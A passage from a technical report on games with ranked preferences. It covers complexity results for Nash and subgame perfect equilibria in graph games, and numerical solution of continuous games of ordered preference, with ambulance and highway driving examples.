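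The suspect game is a two-player game whose winning strategies correspond to Nash equilibria in the original multiplayer game. One player proposes a joint move, with one action for each original player. The other accepts it or picks a different next state that a single original player could have caused by changing their action. All players who could have caused it become suspects, and later deviations may rule some of them out. The proposer wins if no remaining suspect prefers the resulting play to the proposed one.

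The method covers only strategies without randomisation because of known undecidability results. Bouyer and colleagues cite proofs by Ummels and Wojtczak that no algorithm can decide whether a Nash equilibrium exists if chance makes some of the moves, even for reachability or Büchi aims, and that a similar result holds if the players may randomise. By contrast, games with chance remain solvable when a player with ranked aims faces a single opponent.

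Each player has a list of reachability aims or a list of Büchi aims, and an order on the resulting lists of ones and zeros. Besides the lexicographic and counting orders, the orders include:

- the subset order, in which a play is at least as good as another if it meets every aim the other meets;
- the "maximise" order, in which only the most important aim that a play meets counts, so that 100 ties with 111 and both beat 011;
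- any order computed by a Boolean circuit, a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates that takes two lists and reports whether the second is at least as good.

The table shows the complexity of the constrained existence problem, where the equilibrium must give each player a result within stated bounds.

| Order | Büchi aims | Reachability aims |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise | P | NP-complete |
| Subset | P | NP-complete |
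| Lexicographic | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Counting | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Boolean circuit | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

With a single aim per player, the problem is in P for Büchi conditions and NP-complete for reachability. The maximise order therefore leaves both problems in the same complexity classes, while a full lexicographic ranking moves each up a class. A designer who only needs to know the best aim achieved can use the maximise order.

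For a single player against an opponent, a strict ranking of Büchi aims was easier to handle than a count of them. For equilibria, that advantage mostly disappears, since the constrained existence problem is NP-complete for both orders. The orders may still differ in how hard it is to decide whether any equilibrium exists. This problem is NP-complete for the counting order, but Bouyer and colleagues place it only between P and NP for the lexicographic order. In turn-based games with ranked Büchi aims, an equilibrium always exists, so only the constrained problem is of interest.

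Under the subset order with reachability aims, finding an equilibrium is NP-complete, yet deciding what one player can guarantee is PSPACE-complete. To guarantee a list of targets, a player must visit all of them despite the other players' resistance and remember which ones remain. To punish a player for deviating from a candidate play, the coalition only has to keep that player away from every target the candidate play misses, which is a single safety condition.

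Bouyer and colleagues require every departure to be at most as good as the equilibrium. When some outcomes are unranked, this is stricter than requiring that no departure is better. With the stricter definition, an equilibrium under the subset order is also an equilibrium under every order in which meeting more aims is never worse. If a modeller knows what the other drivers at a junction want but not how they rank those aims, such an equilibrium holds for any ranking they might have. However, such an equilibrium may not exist.

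Bouyer and colleagues also give an example in which two wireless devices repeatedly choose whether to raise their transmission power, and each weighs bandwidth against energy use. A designer can express this trade-off as ordered Büchi conditions on the power levels. There is an equilibrium in which both devices settle at power level 1 forever, and another in which both settle at level 2. The designer can use the bounds in the constrained problem to ask for a particular equilibrium.

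The lexicographic results also cover secure equilibria, in which each player's first priority is to achieve its own aim and its second is to make the others fail at theirs.

The input size in all these bounds includes the table of joint moves. With k players and two actions each, a state has 2ᵏ joint moves, so even a problem in P can be impractical to solve for thirty players.

### A temporal aim above a running cost

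An arbiter that must answer every request and should use little energy ranks a temporal aim above low average energy use. Gutierrez, Murano and colleagues study games between players with aims ranked in this way. The players move simultaneously and use finite-memory strategies. In *Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Lexicographic Preferences* (2017), the first aim is a Büchi condition and the second is a mean payoff. In *Equilibria for games with combined qualitative and quantitative objectives* (2020), the first aim can be any formula of linear temporal logic.

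The main result concerns strict ε-equilibria, in which a player who departs never improves on the first aim and always gains less than ε on the second. Deciding whether one exists is 2EXPTIME-complete in the 2020 setting, even if a departing player may use unlimited memory. Synthesis from temporal logic is already 2EXPTIME-complete without the running cost, so adding it doesn't raise the complexity class.

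The difference between "less than" and "at most" matters because of the memory problem that arises when a parity condition is ranked above an average. Suppose a dispatcher with no preferences sends a van to shop 1, shop 2 or a service bay. A shop earns 10 for each turn the van spends there, but both shops want above all that the van visits the service bay infinitely often. At the start, each shop may leave for a private van that also meets this aim and earns 6 for shop 1 or 5 for shop 2. Is there an ε-equilibrium with ε = ½ in which both stay?

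If a departure could gain ½ or less, shop 1 would need an average of at least 5.5 and shop 2 at least 4.5, for a total of at least 10. A finite-memory dispatcher eventually repeats a cycle that includes at least one turn at the service bay, where nobody earns anything, so the total stays below 10. A dispatcher with an unbounded counter can make the service visits ever rarer and reach exactly 10. The answer would therefore be yes only for an idealised controller, since no real one has an unbounded counter.

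With the strict definition, the averages must exceed 5.5 and 4.5, which no dispatcher can achieve. If ε is 0.6, the averages must exceed 5.4 and 4.4, and a cycle with one service visit in every hundred turns is enough. In general, a schedule that meets strict bounds exceeds them by some margin, so a long enough repeating cycle can average slightly less and still meet them. Finite and unlimited memory then give the same answer.

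### Automata that compare two plays

Each of these methods depends on a particular kind of aim. To avoid developing a new method for every new combination of aims, Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin describe a player's preferences by a parity automaton that reads two plays side by side, taking one vertex from each play at every step. The automaton accepts if the player prefers the second play.

For a player with a single Büchi aim, which is to visit a set B infinitely often, the automaton needs three colours. It assigns 3 when the first play is in B, 2 when only the second play is, and 1 when neither is. The highest colour that appears infinitely often is then even exactly when the second play visits B infinitely often and the first does not.

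Comparing arrival times is just as easy and takes three states. One means that neither play has reached the target. Another, the only one with an even colour, means that the second play got there first. The third means that the first play arrived earlier or at the same time. The automaton doesn't count moves, even though there are infinitely many possible arrival times. But Bansal and others have proved that no such automaton can compare mean payoffs in general, so the results of Gutierrez and colleagues don't follow from this approach.

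For ranked aims, write x ≺₁ y if the player prefers y to x at level 1, and x ≺₂ y for level 2. The player prefers y overall if

x ≺₁ y, or neither x ≺₁ y nor y ≺₁ x holds, and x ≺₂ y.

A program can build an automaton for each part. Swapping the two inputs turns x ≺₁ y into y ≺₁ x, and adding 1 to every colour turns a condition into its negation. The program runs the automata together and converts the combined condition into a single parity condition, which can make the automaton larger.

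With two reachability aims, the automaton keeps four bits, which record whether each play has visited each target. Of the 16 states, only the six where the second play's list is lexicographically higher have an even colour. The bits can only change from 0 to 1, so every run eventually stays in one state. With n aims, this construction has 4ⁿ states, or 4,096 for six aims.

The automata are separate from the graph and from each other, so a designer can change one player's ranking without rebuilding the model. Preferences can also depend on the past. For example, a player may prefer target B to target C only if it has already visited A. Such preferences may be inconsistent, but checking whether an automaton's preferences are transitive is computationally easy.

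### Values without numbers

When preferences only compare plays, the value of a vertex can't be a number, so *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of plays. A play π belongs to this set if the player has a strategy for which every possible resulting play is preferred to π. The automaton determines whether one play is preferred to another, and ties may count. If plays have numerical costs and the lowest cost the player can guarantee is c\*, the set contains the plays that cost c\* or more, so it carries the same information as c\*.

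An optimal strategy works for all plays in the set at once, and such a strategy may not exist. For example, the maintenance robot, which should replace a part as late as possible, has no optimal strategy. For any given play, it can wait at least as long before replacing the part, so the value contains every play, but no single waiting time is long enough for all of them.

In another of their examples, the player can visit either of two unranked targets but can't be sure of visiting both. For each target, some strategy matches a play that visits it, but no strategy matches both plays. Neither problem arises when the ranking is complete and has finitely many classes of outcome.

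Deciding whether the player can beat one given lasso is again as hard as solving a parity game. Deciding whether any play can be beaten at all is PSPACE-complete. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues leave a large gap, between PSPACE and 2EXPTIME, for the complexity of deciding whether an optimal strategy exists.

The main tool is an alternating automaton, which may split into several copies instead of moving to a single next state. At an "or" split, at least one copy must accept, and at an "and" split, all of them must. To recognise the value of a vertex, the automaton reads a play π and simulates another play ρ at the same time. Its state is a triple (v, u, q), where v is the current vertex of π, u is the current vertex of ρ, and q is the state of the preference automaton A that compares them.

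If u belongs to the player, the automaton makes an "or" split over the possible moves, because one good move is enough. If u belongs to the opponent, it makes an "and" split, because the player must be ready for every move. Together with a starting state, this gives

1 + |V|² · |A|

states, where |V| is the number of vertices and |A| is the number of states of the preference automaton. With 100 vertices and 16 preference states, the automaton has 160,001 states.

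### From 2EXPTIME to PSPACE

The same method can be used to find equilibria. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues prove that a play π is an equilibrium outcome exactly when, for every player i, the coalition of the other players has a strategy that follows π as long as i does and never allows a result that i prefers to that of π.

One direction holds because the other players' strategies in an equilibrium have the property by definition. For the other direction, the players follow π and punish whoever leaves it first, as in the existence proof. Punishments for different players apply after different histories, so they never conflict.

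For each player, the alternating automaton needs one extra bit to record whether the imagined play is still following π. An "and" split at the start requires the automata for all players to accept, so their sizes add instead of multiplying. With three players and 16 preference states per player, these states contribute 16 + 16 + 16 = 48 to the total, whereas a product would contribute 16³ = 4,096.

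An equilibrium exists if this automaton accepts at least one play. An algorithm can check this by converting the automaton into an ordinary one. The ordinary automaton can be exponentially larger, so the algorithm builds only the part it is exploring. The existence problem and its constrained version are therefore both in PSPACE. Both are PSPACE-complete, and the hardness holds even with one player, where the problem is to decide whether there is a play to which the player prefers no other.

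The previous bound was much worse. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin had reduced the problem to a game with three players, in which a first prover builds the candidate play, a challenger departs from it, and a second prover punishes the departure. They needed two provers because a single prover could see the departure and then improve the rest of the candidate play until the departure looked unprofitable. The first prover therefore plays without seeing what the challenger does, and this hidden information made the algorithm doubly exponential in the number of players.

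An alternating automaton avoids the difficulty because the candidate play is its input. All copies of the automaton read the same play, whichever deviations they simulate, so the construction does not have to hide information from any player.

The method can also decide whether some equilibrium satisfies a formula of linear temporal logic, a problem that is also PSPACE-complete. Synthesis from such a formula is far harder, because the strategy must enforce the formula against every opponent. A designer can also ask for a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, one where no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for another. The algorithm for this uses exponential space.

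If an equilibrium exists, one exists with finite-memory strategies, though its play may take exponentially many steps to start repeating. These are worst-case bounds, and Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues report no running times.

### Prover and Challenger

The punishments in a Nash equilibrium can be threats that players would have no incentive to carry out, so a test for subgame perfection must check the punishments too. Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues do this with a game between Prover, who claims that a subgame perfect equilibrium exists, and Challenger, who disputes it.

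One way to describe preferences is to give each player a finite set of payoffs, a parity automaton for each payoff that accepts the plays with that payoff, and an explicit list of which payoffs the player prefers to which. A player with n ranked aims has 2ⁿ payoffs.

The game proceeds as follows.

1. Prover announces a payoff for each player and suggests a move.
2. Challenger accepts the move or makes the owner of the current vertex choose a different one.
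3. After a departure by player j, Prover announces new payoffs. Player j must not prefer the new payoff to any that Prover had announced for j before j's recent departures. This record grows while j is the only one departing and starts afresh when another player departs.

Prover wins in three cases. In the first, the departures stop and the play has the payoffs announced last. In the second, two or more players depart infinitely often, and Prover wins because a change of strategy by one player can never produce such a play. In the third, only one player departs infinitely often, and that player doesn't prefer the final payoff to any on the record. Prover has a winning strategy exactly when a subgame perfect equilibrium with the initially announced payoffs exists.

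The exit-or-pass game shows how Challenger can win. Player 1 can exit to c, and player 2 can exit to d. As before, player 1 prefers d to c and c to looping, while player 2 prefers looping to d and d to c.

1. Suppose Prover announces a loop. Challenger makes player 1 exit, and the play ends at c. Player 1 prefers c to looping, so Prover may not announce c, and anything else is false.
2. Suppose Prover announces c. Challenger makes player 1 pass. Prover may not announce d now, because player 1 prefers it to c, and announcing a loop fails as in step 1. If Prover announces c again, player 2 has to pass. Challenger makes player 2 exit to d instead, which player 2 prefers to c, so Prover is stuck again.
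3. Suppose Prover announces d. At some point Prover must suggest that player 2 exits, and Challenger makes player 2 pass. Prover may not announce a loop, and c fails as in step 2, so Prover has to announce d again. If this goes on for ever, player 2 is the only one who departs, and the play loops, which player 2 prefers to d.

Challenger wins in every case, which confirms that the game has no subgame perfect equilibrium.

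A position of the Prover game contains the announced payoffs, the record of departures and the current state of every payoff automaton. For n players with ℓ payoffs each, automata with Q states and a graph with |E| edges, the number of positions is of the order of

|E| · ℓⁿ · n² · 2^ℓ · Q^(ℓn).

For the exit-or-pass game, which has six edges, the formula gives about 110,000 with two-state automata. This value grows exponentially with the number of players and the number of payoffs. Solving the game adds another exponential factor in these numbers, but the total remains exponential, so the constrained existence problem for subgame perfect equilibria is in EXPTIME. Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues also prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, even with two players.

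### Why a narrower class looks harder

They also prove that, with their description of preferences, the constrained existence problem for Nash equilibria is EXPTIME-complete. This seems to contradict the PSPACE result, because a special case can't be harder than the general one. An automaton that compares two plays can express every preference over finitely many regular payoffs, as well as others, such as a preference for arriving as early as possible.

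Both results are correct, because complexity classes relate time or space to the length of the input, and the two approaches write the same preference at very different lengths. Combining separate payoff automata into one comparing automaton requires tracking all of them on both plays at once, which can take Q^(2ℓ) states for ℓ payoffs with Q states per automaton. Ten payoffs with two-state automata can lead to about a million states. The PSPACE algorithm uses space polynomial in the size of the comparing automaton, but that automaton may be exponentially larger than the original description.

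The hardness proof uses this difference. Two players, Eve and Adam, simulate a computation on a tape with n cells. Eve writes down the contents of the tape at each step, the two players choose the next steps, and either can stop the game by reporting an error. Adam has to say which cell is wrong, and a correct report about each cell has its own payoff, so the automaton for each of these payoffs only has to track one cell. A single automaton that recognised every possible error would have to store the contents of the whole tape, which for three symbols and 20 cells means 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possibilities.

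If the number of payoffs per player is fixed, Q^(2ℓ) is polynomial in Q, so the two descriptions lead to the same complexity class. The constrained problem for Nash equilibria is then PSPACE-complete, and it is PSPACE-hard even with two payoffs per player.

Bouyer and colleagues had placed the problem between PSPACE and EXPTIME for players with a single aim described by a Büchi automaton. Such a player has two payoffs, so the result for two payoffs implies that the problem is PSPACE-complete in turn-based games.

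For subgame perfect equilibria, the problem stays EXPTIME-complete even when the number of payoffs is fixed at three per player, as long as the number of players can grow. In the proof, each tape cell has its own referee, who prefers to stop the game after an error in that cell. Subgame perfection ensures that some referee stops it, whereas a Nash equilibrium doesn't require this after histories that its play never reaches.

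It is not known whether an algorithm can find subgame perfect equilibria when players' preferences are given by automata that compare plays. Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues conjecture that the problem is undecidable, because a related rational synthesis problem is.

In the table below, "within bounds" refers to the constrained existence problem.

| Preferences | Moves | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
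| Ranked Büchi aims | simultaneous | Nash, within bounds | NP-complete |
| Ranked reachability aims | simultaneous | Nash, within bounds | PSPACE-complete |
| Temporal formula above mean payoff | simultaneous | strict ε-Nash, existence | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| One comparing automaton per player | in turn | is a given lasso a Nash outcome? | equivalent to solving parity games |
| One comparing automaton per player | in turn | Nash, existence or within bounds | PSPACE-complete |
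| One comparing automaton per player | in turn | Pareto-optimal Nash, existence | PSPACE-hard, in exponential space |
| One comparing automaton per player | in turn | subgame perfect, within bounds | open |
| One automaton per payoff | in turn | Nash, within bounds | EXPTIME-complete |
| One automaton per payoff, number of payoffs fixed | in turn | Nash, within bounds | PSPACE-complete |
| One automaton per payoff, number fixed or not | in turn | subgame perfect, within bounds | EXPTIME-complete |

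## Computing equilibria in continuous games

Algorithms for games on graphs search through finitely many vertices. Continuous games have no finite set to search, so their solvers use derivatives to set up equations that must hold at an equilibrium, then solve them numerically. Ranked aims make this harder because each player has a chain of minimisation problems instead of one.

*You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil, 2024; journal version Lee et al., 2025) introduced the game of ordered preference for this situation and a method for solving it. Both versions number the levels in the opposite order to this report, where level 1 is the most important.

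### Each player's nested problem

Player i chooses a list of numbers zⁱ, which for a vehicle are its position, speed and acceleration at every time step. Player i has K costs, J₁ to J_K, in order of importance. With the other players' choices z⁻ⁱ held fixed, player i solves a nested minimisation. The player first minimises J₁ over all zⁱ that satisfy the player's private constraints, written g = 0 and h ≥ 0, then minimises J₂ over the minimisers of J₁, and so on down to J_K. For a vehicle, the constraints are the laws of motion and the edges of the road.

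There are also shared constraints, such as a minimum distance between vehicles, which involve several players and bind all of them. The solution is therefore a generalised Nash equilibrium.

Finding a global equilibrium is intractable in practice, so the method looks for a local one. Lee and colleagues (2026) define this as a point where no player can lower their cost at the last level by moving less than a small distance ε within the set that the more important levels allow. Minimisation at those levels is also local, so a driver who passes an obstacle on the left may be in equilibrium even if passing on the right would be better at level 1.

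### From a chain of problems to one system

The method relies on the KKT conditions, the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum. They attach a number called a multiplier to each constraint, which measures how much the minimum cost would fall if the constraint were slightly looser. With multipliers λ for h ≥ 0 and μ for g = 0, the conditions are

∇J − λᵀ∇h − μᵀ∇g = 0, g = 0, h ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0, λᵀh = 0.

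The first equation is the stationarity condition, which requires the constraint terms to balance any remaining slope in the cost. The last is the complementarity condition, under which each inequality either holds with equality or has a multiplier of zero.

For a player with three levels, the recursion works as follows.

1. Replace the level 1 problem with its KKT conditions, which involve z and the multipliers λ₁ and μ₁.
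2. Minimise J₂ over z, λ₁ and μ₁ together, subject to those conditions. The multipliers have become variables of the level 2 problem.
3. Write down the KKT conditions of this larger problem. Each condition from step 1 is now a constraint, so it needs a multiplier of its own.
4. Minimise J₃ over z and all the multipliers so far, subject to the conditions from step 3.

More levels repeat the pattern, and the system roughly doubles in size each time.

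The replacement in step 1 is exact if the level 1 problem is convex. Otherwise, the KKT conditions can also hold at points that are not minima, and optimizing a lower level may select one of them. Suppose the level 1 cost is 1 − x² for x between −1 and 1, and the level 2 cost is x². The level 1 cost is lowest at x = −1 and x = 1, but the KKT conditions also hold at x = 0, where the slope is zero. The level 2 cost is lowest at x = 0, so the method would return that point even though it is the worst possible one for the most important aim.

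### A two-level problem by hand

Take again the speed limit of 50 km/h and the level 1 cost max(0, v − 50), which has a kink at 50, and let the driver's second aim be to drive at 60. Lee and colleagues remove such kinks with an extra variable s, which stands for the excess speed. Level 1 becomes

minimise s subject to s − v + 50 ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0.

Let p and q be the multipliers of the two constraints. The stationarity conditions are p = 0 for v and 1 − p − q = 0 for s, so q = 1. Complementarity requires qs = 0, so s = 0, and the first constraint then gives v ≤ 50. Solving the KKT conditions therefore gives every speed that is best at level 1.

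Level 2 minimises (v − 60)² over v, s, p and q subject to these conditions, and the answer is v = 50.

Numerical solvers have trouble with the constraints s ≥ 0 and qs = 0. Since q = 1, the second constraint forces s to be 0 and makes the first redundant, so the level 2 multipliers are not unique. The multiplier for qs = 0 only has to exceed the one for s ≥ 0 by 20, so they could be 20 and 0, or 1,020 and 1,000. Standard solvers assume regularity conditions that rule this out, but complementarity constraints violate those conditions at every feasible point. When these conditions fail, an optimum may not satisfy the KKT conditions of the combined problem.

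The remedy is to relax the constraint. Instead of requiring the products to be zero, the solver requires their sum to be at most a small positive number σ:

p(s − v + 50) + qs ≤ σ.

With p = 0 and q = 1, this becomes s ≤ σ. The driver may now exceed the limit by σ and does so because level 2 rewards it. The solution is v = 50 + σ, which is 51 for σ = 1 and 50.001 for σ = 0.001, and it approaches 50 as σ shrinks.

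### Solving for all players at once

In a game, the solver relaxes each player's combined problem in this way, writes down its KKT conditions and joins them into one system. It adds the shared constraints with a single set of multipliers common to all players, which Lee and colleagues describe as making everyone equally responsible for satisfying the constraints. The common multiplier gives clearance between vehicles the same weight for every player, measured in units of that player's least important cost.

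The joint system is a mixed complementarity problem, in which some expressions must be zero and others must form complementary pairs. The PATH solver handles such problems with a form of Newton's method. The procedure starts from a guess of all zeros and a small positive σ. It solves the system, reduces σ, and starts the next round from the solution just found. It stops when every product is below a tolerance. It also stops if the solution has almost stopped changing, but the result is then less precise.

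The theoretical guarantees for shrinking σ are weaker than the hand calculation might suggest. *Solving mathematical programs with complementarity constraints arising in nonsmooth optimal control* (2023) reviews several relaxations for a single decision-maker. For one similar to the relaxation used here, the relaxed problems are regular near a solution, and their solutions converge to C-stationary points. Every suitably regular optimum is C-stationary, but a C-stationary point may still have a direction in which the cost falls. More elaborate relaxations converge to a narrower class of points.

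### An ambulance behind a car

Lee and colleagues illustrate the method with an ambulance and a passenger car on a highway. Each vehicle is a point that chooses its acceleration at every time step. It has three costs:

- Goal: how far short of its goal the vehicle is at the last step.
- Speed: the amount by which it breaks the upper or lower speed limit, added up over all steps.
- Effort: the sum of its squared accelerations.

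The ambulance ranks the goal first and speed second, while the car ranks speed above the goal. Both rank effort last, and they must keep a minimum distance apart. In the solution that Lee and colleagues plot, the vehicles move along a single line. The ambulance slows down to avoid the car, and the car temporarily exceeds the speed limit to avoid the ambulance.

Whether a car whose first aim is to obey the speed limit should do that depends on where the distance constraint enters the nesting, as a simpler version of the scene shows. The car starts 10 metres ahead of the ambulance and must finish at least 6 metres ahead. If the ambulance drives x metres and the car drives y, then x can be at most y + 4. Each can drive up to 50 metres within the speed limit. The goal is 60 metres from the ambulance's starting point and 50 metres from the car's.

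One option is to impose the constraint only in the outermost problem, after the more important levels have narrowed the choices. Level 1 then does not depend on the other vehicle. The ambulance has to drive at least 60 metres, and the car may drive at most 50, even if speeding would prevent a crash. The distance constraint limits the ambulance to 54 metres, so no pair of choices satisfies all three conditions and there is no equilibrium.

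The other option is to put the constraint in the innermost problem, so that level 1 optimises only over safe moves. Let x be the distance the ambulance drives and y the distance the car drives, both in metres. If x = 57, the car must drive at least 53 metres, and driving exactly 53 minimises its speeding. If y = 53, the ambulance can't drive further than 57 metres without coming too close to the car. Neither can improve, so this pair is an equilibrium, as is every other pair with y between 50 and 56 and x = y + 4. At y = 50 the ambulance gives up 6 metres of progress, while at y = 56 it gives up none and the car speeds the most.

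The equations of Lee and colleagues use the first option. The conditions that replace the inner levels contain only private constraints, and the shared constraints appear only in the outermost problem. Under these equations, a car that can obey the limit must obey it, which contradicts the plotted solution and the accompanying text. The relaxation doesn't seem to explain the contradiction, since it allowed an excess of only σ in the hand calculation.

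Later work takes the second option. De las Heras Molins, Roy-Almonacid and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference*, put collision avoidance in the innermost problem and explain that a vehicle should break the speed limit only to avoid a collision. Lee and colleagues (2026) also place all constraints there. This matches what most people would want from a car, but it makes the computation less reliable. Without the distance constraint, the highway vehicles' level 1 problems are convex and their KKT conditions are exact. The distance constraint keeps each vehicle outside a circle around another, which is not a convex constraint, so adding it may cause the KKT conditions to admit false solutions at the most important level.

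A designer may also want to limit how much the ambulance can exceed the speed limit. Lee and colleagues suggest adding an absolute maximum speed as an aim ranked above reaching the goal.

### One hundred conflicts on a highway

The main experiment adds a second passenger car. The ambulance starts behind both cars on a road 56 metres long and 13 metres wide, with a speed limit of 5.6 metres per second, or about 20 km/h. The vehicles must stay 5.6 metres apart. Lee and colleagues built ten scenarios in which at least one vehicle could not fully achieve all its aims, then drew ten random starting states around each. These 100 cases were chosen to be difficult, so they can't be used to estimate how often a ranking would matter in ordinary traffic.

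For comparison, a weighted-sum baseline solved the same games. It gave effort weight 1, the second aim weight a, and the most important aim weight a², with a set to 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50. Both methods used the PATH solver.

The ranked method failed to converge in six of the 100 cases, while the weighted sums always converged. In those six, the three vehicles were almost in a straight line. Lee and colleagues suspect that these cases lie on the boundary between different kinds of solution, such as passing on the left and passing on the right. All the comparisons exclude the six cases, so they describe the ranked method only where it converged. A vehicle that relied on this method would need a fallback plan for when it fails to converge.

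The table shows the ambulance's cost under the weighted sum minus its cost under the ranked method, averaged over the other 94 cases, with the spread. A positive number means the weighted sum did worse.

| a | Weights | Level 1: distance short of goal | Level 2: speed violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.168 ± 0.004 | −1.76 ± 0.54 |
| 10 | 1, 10, 100 | 0.179 ± 0.003 | −1.87 ± 0.54 |
| 30 | 1, 30, 900 | 0.043 ± 0.044 | −0.22 ± 0.70 |
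| 50 | 1, 50, 2,500 | 0.046 ± 0.055 | −0.01 ± 1.03 |

As the ranking requires, the ranked ambulance gets closer to its goal and, on average, breaks the speed limit more to do so, but the differences are small. If the costs are in metres, as their definitions imply, the largest average gap at level 1 is 18 centimetres, or about 0.3% of the length of the road. With a = 30 or more, the gap is under 5 centimetres and the spread is as large as the gap.

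The choice of method made almost no difference for the two passenger cars. Their average gaps are zero at both levels, apart from 0.002 for one car at level 1 when a is 50. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the method respects a ranking, but gives little reason to expect drivers to notice the improvement over a well-chosen weighted sum.

### Why larger weights did not steadily help

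Raising a from 1 to 10 didn't help the ambulance at all, but raising it to 30 removed about three quarters of the gap. The table itself suggests why. With a = 1, the weighted ambulance stops 0.168 metres shorter than the ranked one and saves 1.76 units of speed violation. Since the weights are a² and a, the extra distance is worth the extra speeding only if

a² × 0.168 > a × 1.76,

which means that a must be above about 10.5. The figures for a = 10 give almost the same threshold. This is a rough estimate, because it uses averages and ignores effort, but it fits the pattern. At 1 and 10 the weight is too small to make the ambulance speed up, and at 30 it is large enough.

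Above the threshold, an average gap of more than 4 centimetres remained. This is unexpected, because a large enough finite weight can reproduce the ranking exactly for a single driver with kinked costs like these.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to poor numerical conditioning. When a is 50, one term of the cost has 2,500 times the weight of another, and a small relative error in the large term can exceed the small term itself. They also tested every whole number a from 1 to 50 from a single starting state. In all 50 solutions, the ambulance finished further from its goal than under the ranked method. Increasing a helped at first, but the trajectories at 30 and 50 were worse again.

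Conditioning is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, and a factor of 2,500 is not extreme for standard floating-point arithmetic. The solver may instead have reached different equilibria under different weights. When a single decision-maker raises the weight on one of two aims, the result for that aim never gets worse. In a game, the other drivers adapt to the change, so even a perfect solver can't guarantee this.

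To partly account for multiple equilibria when comparing whole trajectories, Lee and colleagues solved each ranked game from 20 initial guesses and measured the distance from the weighted solution to the nearest result. With larger weights, the distances varied widely, and some were close to zero. So a weighted sum sometimes finds a ranked equilibrium, but an engineer can't tell from the weight alone whether it has.

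### Changing the ranking at a junction and on a road

In a second experiment, two cars at a junction each have four ranked aims: reaching the goal, obeying a speed limit of 10 metres per second, staying in lane and saving fuel. Car 1 ranks reaching its goal above the speed limit, and car 2 does the reverse. The cars replan at every time step and carry out only the first action of each plan. At first, car 1 breaks the speed limit to reach its goal by the final step. Car 2 stays within the limit and doesn't reach its goal.

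This single example has no weighted baseline, so it shows only that the method can handle four levels. Lee and colleagues (2026) solved the junction again with a smaller system of equations and found the same division of roles.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues show the effect of the ranking more clearly, because they changed only the ranking between two versions of the same scenario. Two cars drive in opposite directions, and an ambulance tries to get past them. On a highway without pedestrians, the cars would rather leave their lanes than brake hard. One moves slightly out of its lane to let the ambulance through, and the other briefly leaves the road. In a town, the cars rank staying on the road higher, because there may be pedestrians beside it. The first car then keeps to the edge of its lane, and the other turns sharply towards the centre of the road. These solutions are approximate,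 because the vehicles took turns to plan instead of solving one joint system.

### What a computed solution leaves open

The solutions PATH returns satisfy first-order conditions, but this does not prove that they are even local equilibria. In 2026, Lee and colleagues added a second-derivative test that can certify a local equilibrium, though they acknowledge that it is hard to carry out in general.

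A game may also have many equilibria, as the simplified highway scene does, and vehicles that compute their plans separately may choose different ones. Suppose the ambulance drives 60 metres, expecting the car to make room, while the car drives 50 metres, expecting the ambulance to hold back. Each follows its part of an equilibrium, but both end up in the same place, 60 metres from where the ambulance started. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) studies this problem for two vehicles in a narrow space and connects it with recent news reports of autonomous vehicles in deadlock.

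Solvers based on derivatives usually return one equilibrium per initial guess, so they can miss many others. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) instead searches over possible paths and uses weights on the players to choose among equilibria. In a simulated race, the robot with priority takes the inside lane at the last turn and wins. However, each robot has a single cost function rather than ranked aims.

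The plans are also open-loop: each player commits to a full sequence of actions in advance. Such a plan can't include a rule like "if the car blocks the way, stop". That excludes the empty threats of the turn-based junction, but also sensible caution, such as edging forward to see whether the other driver yields. Replanning at every step lets a vehicle react to what has happened, but each new plan still assumes that the others have settled on theirs. Lee and colleagues leave strategies that respond to new information for future work.

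Finally, the joint system contains every player's costs in order of importance, so whoever sets it up has to know how all the drivers rank their aims. For example, an ambulance may plan on the car ahead speeding up to keep its distance. If that driver treats the speed limit as absolute, the ambulance won't have the space it planned on.

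## The cost of adding priority levels in continuous games

The nested method handled four ranked aims per car at the junction, but it can't handle many more because the size of the problem grows exponentially with the number of levels. Lee and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that faster methods could use theirs as a reference. Two faster methods now exist. One, published by the same group in 2026, solved the same junction with a smaller system of equations that leaves out most of the nested conditions. The other avoids a joint system by letting the players reply to each other in turn.

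### Where the growth comes from

The nested method turns the KKT conditions of one priority level into constraints of the next, so each new level keeps all the previous level's unknowns and adds a multiplier for each of its equations and inequalities.

A player who chooses n = 10 numbers subject to m_E = 3 equality constraints and m_I = 2 inequality constraints has 15 unknowns at level 1, namely the 10 choices and 5 multipliers. The unknowns must satisfy 15 equations (10 for stationarity, 3 equality constraints and 2 complementarity conditions) and 4 inequalities, because the two inequality constraints and their multipliers must not be negative. Level 2 keeps the 15 unknowns and adds a multiplier for each of the 15 equations and 4 inequalities, which makes 34 unknowns. It has 34 equations and 8 inequalities, so level 3 has 34 + 34 + 8 = 76 unknowns.

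In general, a player with K levels has

2^(K−1) · (n + m_E + K·m_I)

unknowns. Four players of this kind have 672 unknowns with four levels and 3,200 with six. Extra players only add to the total, and a longer planning horizon increases n and the number of constraints in proportion. Only extra levels multiply the size.

### Leaving out the conditions on inherited multipliers

From level 2 onwards, the nested method optimises over the inherited multipliers as well as the player's moves. This adds a stationarity condition with respect to each inherited multiplier, and a complementarity condition for each one constrained to be nonnegative. Neither kind of condition directly concerns driving.

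The reduced system drops both kinds, along with the multipliers that later levels would have attached to them. For every level, it keeps stationarity with respect to the player's own moves, the original constraints and their complementarity conditions. Level k then needs (k − 1)n multipliers for the stationarity equations of the more important levels, k·m_I for the inequality constraints and their complementarity conditions, and m_E for the equality constraints. With the n moves, the total over K levels is

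(1 + K(K−1)/2)·n + K·m_E + (K(K+1)/2)·m_I.

This grows with the square of K. The four players now have 408 unknowns with four levels and 880 with six.

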